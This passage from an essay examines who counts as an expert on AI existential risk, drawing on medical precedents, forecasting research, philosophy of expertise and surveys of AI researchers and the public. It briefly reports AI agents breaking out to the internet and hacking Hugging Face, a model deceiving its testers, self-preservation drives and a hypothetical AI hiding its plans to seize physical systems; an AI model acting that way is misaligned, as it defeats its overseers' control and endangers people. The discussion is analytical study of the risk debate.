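Yampolskiy's description of a public that leaves medicine to doctors is more accurate for tumours than for medical subjects that make headlines. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper on 12 children in which the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella. Columnists and parents took up the argument, and reporters pressed the prime minister, Tony Blair, to say whether his baby son had been given the vaccine. Cardiff University researchers surveyed the British public in 2002 and found that 53% assumed equal coverage of the two sides meant there was equal evidence for each. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine. The share of English children who received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

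COVID-19 brought even more lay voices into a medical debate. In March 2020 Donald Trump promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a possible "game changer". Didier Raoult, a distinguished microbiologist, also supported the drug, so a listener who weighted opinions by credentials could have gone wrong too. Within three months, a British trial had found no sign that it benefited hospital patients. Of those who received the drug, 27% died within 28 days, compared with 25% of those who received the usual care, a difference small enough to be chance.

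Heavy coverage evidently fills medical debates with lay opinion too, so AI differs only in degree in this respect. The larger difference is that in medicine, the trial then gave doctors and reporters something better to cite than their own authority, even though it didn't persuade everyone.

### Three questions about AI

Whether AI risk resembles medicine depends on the question. The table shows whether the grounds for trusting doctors apply to three questions about AI risk.

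| Ground for deference | Does a current model have a given dangerous ability? | Will AI take over within ten years? | Is a 1% risk worth running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Partly, since models change quickly | Probably not | Does not apply |
| Many similar cases | Yes, testers can repeat a task | None | Comparable choices, but no agreed answers |
| Quick feedback | Hours to months | Ten years, or too late | No outcome settles it |
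| Controlled trials | Often possible | Only for some of the steps | Can inform the choice, not make it |
| Cost of being wrong | Some, to reputation and business | Little for most forecasters | Falls on everyone |

The comparison with medicine works best for abilities that AI models already have, because these can be tested in the same way as drugs. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points out of ten higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. These differences could have been due to chance, and GPT-4 is now long out of date.

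Even here, the evidence is better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a more skilful user may get the model to do what the testers could not. Models also keep changing, which by Shanteau's criteria makes them a harder subject for expertise than tumours. A mammogram means roughly the same thing this year as last, but a tester's sense of what models can't do may be wrong within months.

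Whether AI will take over within ten years is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on what companies and governments do as well as on technical progress. Kahneman and Klein consider long-term political events close to unpredictable. They cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast such events no better than untrained newspaper readers. To illustrate the difficulty, they ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female.

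Forecasts of when AI will arrive have a discouraging record. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied Shanteau's list and found that forecasting AI's arrival has nearly every feature that goes with poor judgment. The paper also examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of when that was.

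Armstrong and colleagues also reported that experts and non-experts had made much the same forecasts, which would weaken the case for giving experts more weight. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded how people had reached their forecasts, and some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted in both groups. When people were sorted roughly by occupation, half of the forecasts from outside AI and futurism put human-level AI more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of those from AI researchers. The groups' forecasts did differ, but the data are sparse and don't show which group was more accurate.

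One old dispute offers some support to both insiders and outsiders. In 1955 the computer scientists who proposed the first conference on AI expected a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that the optimism would fade. It did, although Armstrong and colleagues think a sensible observer at the time would have trusted the insiders. But Dreyfus also claimed that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language, which chatbots now handle routinely.

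Waiting won't tell us much about most forecasters of takeover. Suppose one puts the chance within ten years at 10% and another at 1%, and the ten years pass safely. The first had given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1.

Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour the second by about 52 to 48. A forecaster who had said 90% would lose much more credibility, because the ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.10, or nearly ten. Years without a takeover can discredit the highest forecasts, but hardly any between LeCun's zero and Hubinger's 10%. If the takeover did happen, there might be no survivors to reassess the forecasters.

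Feedback cannot confirm whether a 1% risk is worth running. A surgeon can say that one patient in a hundred dies from an operation, but the patient decides whether relief from pain is worth that risk. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reasons similarly about AI. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits. They may, but how much they should care is a question of value.

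The surgical comparison also fails because the patient takes the risk alone and can refuse. The philosopher Carissa Véliz points out in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people making decisions about AI are mostly not the ones who bear the risk. Who should decide for everyone is a political question, and medical consent is little help in answering it.

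### Is anyone an expert on extinction?

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that policymakers have often deferred to AI specialists on these matters. Some critics think nobody has earned that deference. Vermeer, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says that predictions of extinction look like quantitative forecasts by qualified people but are better understood as "prophecies", because each rests on untestable assumptions.

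The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case for this view in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable set of events. An astronomer can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

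They argue that a good record on other questions wouldn't make such a judgment trustworthy, because it is almost no evidence of how someone handles very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never a probability below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet by a standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95% chance of scoring higher. This assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, each would need roughly a hundred thousand, which is still impractical.

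Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against anyone who wants governments to treat 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. They also don't always keep to the caution they ask of others. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and say these would probably increase existential risk. That is also a judgment about an unprecedented event, and it needs as much justification as the forecasts they reject. They put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is.

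Some judgments are better informed than others, even without proof. Vermeer's own research shows how much a specialist can learn about extinction. His team assumed that an AI system had the goal of killing everyone and asked whether it could succeed. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, and that a disease with a death rate of 99.99% would spare more than 800,000 people. But a few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI system would also need to take control of key physical systems, hide its plans and operate without human help. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to bring about, though not impossible.

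In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, replied that an AI system in full control could make some people kill others and could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. The Observatory calls the subject "precisely our expertise", a claim that no record of results can support, but its objection doesn't depend on that claim. Readers can consider whether Vermeer's survivors would be safe if the system stayed in charge, and can do so better once both sides have set out their assumptions.

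Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend breaking the question into parts when an expert's task gives little feedback. Little of this work exists so far. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the probability of catastrophe into four components and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate them.

Partial feedback may also help. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Researchers can check the forecasts against smaller disasters before a larger one happens. The systems estimated the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Success with small accidents would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, since the two may have quite different causes, but it would be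 better evidence than anyone has now.

Medicine has faced problems without precedent too. By the end of 1982, before anyone had identified the virus that causes AIDS, American epidemiologists suspected an infection that spread through blood, because haemophiliacs and a baby who had received transfusions had fallen ill. They had no trials, but they knew how other infections behaved. Official bodies don't always follow the relevant knowledge, however. In March 2020 the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. Specialists in how particles move through air, led by the physicist Lidia Morawska, disagreed, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. In both cases a well-informed guess was worth more than an uninformed one, but in the second, specialists from another field had to correct the official experts.

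Véliz says that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless", but she still thinks that people with good forecasting records are probably closer to the truth. Similarly, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of catastrophe was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. It is reasonable to trust Hinton over a lawyer on how neural networks learn, and also to believe him when he says that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk.

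## Who counts as an expert on AI risk?

Suppose a television programme on AI risk invites an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to escape human control and an AI researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. Both have doctorates and use terms the viewer has never heard. Telling the viewer to trust the expert doesn't help, because each guest has some claim to expertise.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts without becoming an expert. The problem is at least as old as Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar assessments by qualified people, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

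### Choosing between the two guests

Viewers can judge some arguments for themselves. They need no training to see why a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stay switched on. Whether real systems will behave that way is a technical question, and Goldman thinks a novice facing such a question can mostly just watch how the debate goes. If one guest answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Quick, fluent replies are weaker evidence, since they may only show practice in debating.

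Agreement from other experts is often worth less than it looks, as Goldman shows with some probability theory. Let H be the claim that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. When a researcher, X, believes H, a listener should multiply the odds of H by

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second researcher, Y, agrees, the listener should multiply again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

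Suppose the listener thinks H is 50% likely, and that X would believe H 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. X's belief is then three times as likely if H is true, so learning of it raises the probability of H to 75%. An equally reliable researcher who reached the same view independently would raise it further, to 90%. But a disciple who would have agreed with X whether or not H was true adds no evidence, so the probability would stay at 75% even if a thousand such disciples agreed.

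Safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few books are partly repeating one another, as are AI researchers who dismiss the danger because everyone in their laboratory does. Anyone counting signatures or majorities on either side first needs some idea of how many people worked out their view for themselves.

AI researchers usually have better credentials than specialists in AI safety. But the people who award a chair or a prize in machine learning are judging someone's work in that field, not their knowledge of how humans could lose control of AI. Credentials in AI safety are newer, and the people who award them tend to take the danger seriously already.

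On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Money can evidently distort expert opinion even in oncology, the field Yampolskiy held up as a model. If only one of the two guests had a stake in the answer, the viewer could lean towards the other, but in AI both usually do.

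Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. A novice who has seen someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, without learning how they make the predictions. The two guests can build up track records on what next year's AI models will be able to do, but not on whether AI will permanently escape human control.

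The viewer may not need to pick a winner. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing existential risk from AI, accepts that there are major figures on both sides. But it argues that anyone who wants to set aside such a large danger, even an expert, needs to be extremely sure of being right. Suppose the safety researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the AI researcher puts it at almost nothing. If the viewer thinks there is just a 1% chance that the safety researcher's figure is the right one, that alone contributes

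0.01 × 10% = 0.1%,

or one chance in a thousand, which is a lot for a risk of extinction. The argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk because most experts do. It also gives a great deal of influence to anyone with a title and a frightening number, so the viewer still has to decide who deserves even that 1%.

### Conversing, contributing and trespassing

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) distinguish interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to hold an interesting conversation with specialists in a field, from contributory expertise, which is the ability to add to the field. They drew the distinction from their own work. Sociologists who study physicists start out knowing nothing about the physics, and with effort they acquire interactional expertise but rarely contributory expertise.

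Contributory expertise doesn't require a certificate. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that government scientists needed local sheep farmers' knowledge of their animals and of how rainwater ran off the hills, but were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans count the farmers as experts, though they reject the phrase "lay expertise" because the knowledge belonged to a small group with long experience, not to the public in general. They also hold that scientists have no more authority than ordinary citizens on technical questions outside their own specialisms.

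By these standards, a leading AI researcher who has never read the safety literature has contributory expertise in machine learning but no expertise in AI safety. A philosopher who can't write code may still know machine learning well enough to discuss it with the people who do it. So the fact that some safety researchers don't program doesn't by itself disqualify them as experts, though they depend on others for experimental results.

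In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) sets a stricter standard, under which an expert on a question needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Trespassers are experts who judge questions in fields where they lack that competence. His best-known example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassing is especially easy on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. The question of whether AI could kill humans is at least as mixed.

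Trespassers might defend themselves by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences seldom succeed. Research on learning casts particular doubt on the third, because people often fail to apply a skill when the setting changes. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle with the same structure about warfare.

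The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, gives an example from each end of the debate, both Nobel laureates. Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of extinction, also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, dismays drug developers with his forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Hassabis is an optimist about AI's benefits, but he is not a sceptic about its risks, since he also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Stephen Hawking, a physicist who warned of the danger, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who dismisses it, are a clearer contrast.

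Ballantyne objects to people giving confident answers outside their fields, but not to their asking questions there. He suggests that researchers who cross into another field work with someone who knows it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient and think that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers allow. But they require a trespasser to have a good sense of whom to defer to, and to take those people's opinions very seriously.

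All this assumes that each field has a recognised group of experts. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, and people in the AI risk debate disagree about this. LeCun treats safety researchers as outsiders to AI research, and Yampolskiy takes the same view of AI researchers who comment on safety.

### What each candidate knows

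A forecast of catastrophe draws on at least six kinds of knowledge, and nobody has all of them.

| Candidate | What they know best | What they often don't know |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | How current systems learn and what might improve them | The research on loss of control |
| AI safety researchers | How systems can end up with the wrong goals or mislead their testers | Whether failures produced in tests will occur in ordinary use |
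| Company insiders | Unreleased models, unpublished incidents and how the company makes decisions | What rival companies have, and how their own work looks from outside |
| Forecasters | How to weigh scattered evidence and put a number on uncertainty | Technical details, and whether their skill extends to extinction |
| Specialists in biosecurity, nuclear weapons and cyber security | What an attacker needs and which defences exist | How fast AI will improve |
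| Social scientists | How companies, governments and the public behave under pressure | What the systems can do |

Assessing the fear that AI will help someone start a pandemic takes expertise in both AI and biosecurity. An AI researcher can test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a virus. A biosecurity specialist knows how much of the work depends on lab practice, where a beginner would fail, and whether a supplier would notice the order. Without the specialist, the AI researcher may assume that correct instructions are enough to produce a weapon. The specialist, in turn, may judge the danger by a model that is a year out of date.

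Specialists in nuclear weapons know how launch orders are checked and how isolated the relevant computers are from the internet. Cyber security practitioners get something close to the quick feedback that makes medical judgment trustworthy, because an attempted break-in either works or doesn't, so their knowledge is the easiest of the six to verify, though it covers only one route to harm.

Social scientists are probably the experts most neglected in public debate. The argument between LeCun and Yampolskiy depends partly on whether people would notice a dangerous system in time and switch it off, which is a question about organisations as much as computers. Nobody can tell from how a neural network works whether a company will delay a product when its rivals won't, or whether two hostile governments can keep an agreement.

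Specialists can stay within their expertise by making their claims conditional. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND, for example, assumed an AI system with a hostile goal, so they didn't need to judge whether such a system would ever exist. But someone must eventually combine the conditional answers, and that person will have to make some judgments outside their own expertise.

### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

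Field's survey gives the most direct evidence on how well AI researchers know the safety literature. Most of the people Field approached had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the 111 respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

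These tendencies overlap. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Familiarity with the safety literature fell off quickly as the concepts became more specialised. The shares who knew each one well or fairly well were:

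- the alignment problem, 47%
- scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 23%
- instrumental convergence, 21%
- coherent extrapolated volition (the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed), 8%

Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. The true share was higher, because about another 16% said they knew a little about it and others recognised the name. Safety researchers, in turn, were less familiar than the other respondents with some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

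Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept is associated with only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). Other comparisons showed larger differences. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought humans could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

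The safety researchers could account for some of this, because they know the terms and worry about the danger as part of their job, but there were very few of them. Every average Field reports for the group is a whole number of sevenths, such as 1.57 (11/7) and 4.71 (33/7), which suggests that only seven people answered those questions.

Field also ran a small experiment in which participants read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story about AI. The warnings produced no clear change in opinion. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one would expect reading them to reduce it, but the test was weak because each text took under five minutes to read and only 87 people got that far.

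People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what "instrumental convergence" means, though most barely knew the term. On this evidence, low familiarity accompanies low concern but doesn't explain much of it. A proper test would teach the arguments to a random half of a group of AI researchers over several weeks and compare the two halves' levels of concern.

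### Bias in both directions

Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. The direction of those biases is what matters to people listening to experts.

Yampolskiy thinks pay makes the AI industry more complacent, but critics such as Ball suspect that it can also encourage alarm, because a dramatic warning advertises the product. Ball also cites Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and thinks such warnings may obscure existing dangers, intentionally or not. Ball doesn't accuse Jacob Coxon or Evan Hubinger of this, and thinks both spoke in good faith.

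If pay can explain both warnings and reassurance, a listener can't use it to decide which to discount. Comparing people who have a stake with similar people who don't, as the study of cancer drugs did, would be more useful. Field's survey permits a rough comparison. People in industry agreed more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. Yampolskiy would predict a gap in this direction, but fewer than twenty respondents worked in industry, so chance could easily have produced it.

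Safety researchers' opinions have a different problem, a selection effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Suppose 95% of safety researchers would call AI dangerous if it were, and 80% would do so even if it weren't, because they already believed it when they entered the field. The ratio in Goldman's formula is then 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, so a listener who put the chance that AI is dangerous at 50% should raise it only to 54% after hearing a safety researcher's warning. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a selection effect can make even an informed opinion weak evidence.

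The same selection happens in reverse among AI researchers, since people who expect AI to end badly have a reason not to build it. Some build it anyway, hoping to make it safer, so the effect is probably weaker at a company like Anthropic than in the profession as a whole.

Money matters in safety research too. Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders to attract funds. In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean reject the idea that the field is a scheme to collect money. They argue that humanity would be better off if the problem proved easy and every safety researcher lost their job, but the researchers would still have a financial interest in keeping those jobs.

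People who changed their minds are more informative, because their first leaning can't explain where they ended up. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks before he began to warn about them. Yampolskiy notes that Oren Etzioni went the other way, from early leader in AI safety to well-known sceptic. A careful count of such converts would be useful, provided it included people who had quietly lost interest.

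### Do insiders know better?

Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by OpenAI's agents. Ball says he could have told that story himself, without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger arrived at 10%.

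In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball blames a wider habit of deference. Commentators assume that the people who make the technology must know best, and the industry has encouraged this by presenting its leaders as geniuses whose work most of us cannot understand. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

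One argument for relying on insiders is that they see systems nobody else can. They work with models months before release, so outsiders who judge the technology by its public products are always somewhat behind. Insiders also know about failures that outsiders hear of later or never. The public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI disclosed it.

This reply is right about present facts. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers knows something that Ball doesn't. But access helps much less with forecasts. People who have seen this year's best model don't thereby know what governments will do in 2035, and an insider who puts the risk at 10% has to explain that number as much as anyone else does. Once the facts are public, outsiders can interpret them well. In Ball's first article, for example, the computer scientist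 Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

The failed predictions Ball complains about would count against insiders only if outsiders had done better, and outsiders have made bad predictions too, as Hubert Dreyfus did about language. Ball, who is not an AI researcher, relies on specialists such as Mitchell, as Levy and Varley would want, but he might not have chosen them if they had disagreed with him.

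It therefore makes sense to ask insiders what they have seen but to treat their conclusions with more caution. Dario Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic could help, because the evaluators would have access to the systems without their careers depending on the company's success. How much it helps will depend on who chooses them and whether they may publish their findings.

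### Can the definition come before the answer?

Yampolskiy says that facts are not subject to a vote, but he defines a sceptic as someone who doubts the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community. He also cites open letters with thousands of signatures as evidence that a consensus exists. He seems to give weight to agreement among safety researchers but not among AI researchers.

This isn't quite a contradiction, because he could say that agreement counts only among people who know the subject. But then the weight of that agreement depends on who belongs to the group. Someone who studied the arguments for years and decided that the danger was negligible would probably stop working in AI safety, so the field would lose a dissenter. The other side's majority has the same defect, because an AI researcher who becomes alarmed and moves into safety work is no longer counted as an AI researcher.

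Collins and Evans call a general form of this difficulty the expert's regress. Critics had told them that nobody can identify the real experts until a controversy ends and it is clear whose claims prevailed. They answer that governments have to act before then, and that experience and skill are real and people can recognise them in advance.

Their answer works better inside an established field than at its edge. Astrologers have long experience and skills that a beginner can't imitate, but Collins and Evans don't want them advising governments, because astrology has no connection with the accepted sciences. They admit that they have almost nothing more to say about which fields should count. Critics who call the fear of superintelligence a religion are in effect classing AI safety with astrology. That is unfair to much of the field, since many safety researchers run experiments on the same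 models as other AI researchers, and anyone with access to the models can repeat those experiments. Claims about superintelligence are harder to check by experiment, though.

Whether people can identify experts on a question before knowing its answer depends on how much their definition of expertise requires. In what Goldman calls the strong sense, an expert has unusually many true beliefs about the main questions in a field. Nobody can apply that standard to AI takeover, because people are still trying to find out what is true. In his weak sense, an expert need only know the existing evidence and arguments and what leading researchers think of them. Ballantyne's definition is similar, and he points out that Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

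Under the weak sense, both sides could agree on a test in advance. A candidate would have to explain each side's case well enough to satisfy its supporters. A sceptic would have to explain instrumental convergence without assuming that the AI is malicious, and a safety researcher would have to explain why many AI researchers doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence. Examiners from both camps would mark the answers without knowing the candidate's own opinion. Field's questionnaire was a crude step towards such a test. It covered concepts from both areas, but it asked people to rate their own knowledge.

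LeCun and Yampolskiy would probably both pass such a test, and some famous people on each side would probably fail it. Passing wouldn't show that someone was right, and the selection effect would remain, because few people who find the whole subject silly would study for the test.

Yampolskiy's proposal for juries of scientists from outside the field deals with that last problem better than his rules about who is an expert. An organiser could choose the jurors before they had a view, so they could not be selected for their opinions. The jurors would then need to learn the subject from teachers both camps had agreed on.

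## How far do experts differ from the public, and from one another?

Giving experts more weight would change the debate over AI risk only if their views differed from the public's. Researchers comparing the two groups must first decide who counts as an expert, and recent surveys have used quite different definitions.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, which covered subjects from technical research to business, policy and ethics. Experts had to live in the United States and confirm that they worked on AI or something close to it. The group therefore includes people who apply AI or study its social effects, as well as AI researchers. Pew had no reliable figures for the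 make-up of the whole profession, so it couldn't adjust the sample to match, and the results describe only the experts who replied.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
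| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |

The experts were much more hopeful than the public about what AI will do, but they wanted much the same rules. They weren't always more optimistic about jobs, either. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, feared losing his work to self-driving trucks, and 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

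Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. If *m* is the share of men in the sample, the overall figure of 56% implies

63*m* + 36(1 − *m*) = 56, which gives *m* ≈ 0.74.

With equal numbers of men and women in the sample, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still roughly three times the public's. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect. The shortage of women in the field therefore explains only a little of the gap.

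Experts' views also vary with where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Industry experts may know their companies better, or may find it harder to think badly of them.

### Why experts are more hopeful

Experts might be more hopeful about AI than the public because they know more about it, or because people who like technology are more likely to study it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) examined both explanations using a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers who were finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. Most of these students had jobs in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI, so they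 were experts only in a loose sense.

On a five-point scale, the students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's. The two groups' support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. Most students favoured AI for medical diagnosis and self-driving cars but were wary of it in weapons and predictive policing, while the public's support varied much less from one use to another. One would expect this difference if the students knew more about what AI does well.

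But the students were also less averse to risk in general and less suspicious of new technology, and among the public these attitudes strongly predicted views on AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from temperament. If so, giving experts more weight would favor people who are comfortable with risk as well as people who know the subject.

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100% to +100%, the academics put the average risk at 19% and the average benefit at 15%. The public saw more risk (35%) and less benefit (−5%).

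Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group turns risk (R) and benefit (B) into an overall judgment of value (V), with 1 standing for 100%:

- Academics: V = −0.10 + 0.62B − 0.20R
- Public: V = −0.04 + 0.70B − 0.36R

They stress that the academics gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them only about twice as much. This is correct, but it accounts for little of the disagreement. If the public had seen the same risks and benefits as the academics and kept its own way of weighing them, its judgment would have been

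−0.04 + 0.70 × 0.15 − 0.36 × 0.19 ≈ 0.

The academics' actual average was −0.04 and the public's was −0.20. On these figures, almost all of the difference comes from disagreement about how risky and useful AI is, and very little from how the groups weigh risk against benefit. This strengthens the case for giving experts' views more weight, since knowledge is relevant to judging how risky and useful something is.

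The study is weak evidence about experts, though. Brauner and colleagues recruited the 119 experts partly through their own professional contacts and asked them to pass the invitation on. More than half described themselves as well-informed about AI or as having only basic knowledge of it, rather than choosing "expert".

### What researchers worry about most

Experts and the public agree more about what could go wrong. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) analysed 4,260 responses from researchers around the world and compared them with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. In June and July 2024, the team had emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published papers on AI and its applications.

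When asked to choose from a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, the public and researchers both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They agreed less after that, with the public ranking worse customer service fourth and researchers ranking less contact between people fourth. They were far apart on benefits, as in Pew's surveys. Among researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, didn't think AI could improve people's lives at all.

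O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who grouped people by how they saw the risks and benefits of AI. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both as high, compared with 21% of the public.

The most quoted result of the UCL survey comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, only 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that extinction gets too much attention in public debate and that most researchers treat AI as a fairly normal technology.

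The 3.4% figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three, so most categories were bound to be small. Separate categories covered worries about alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these could account for as much as 12% of answers, more than malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

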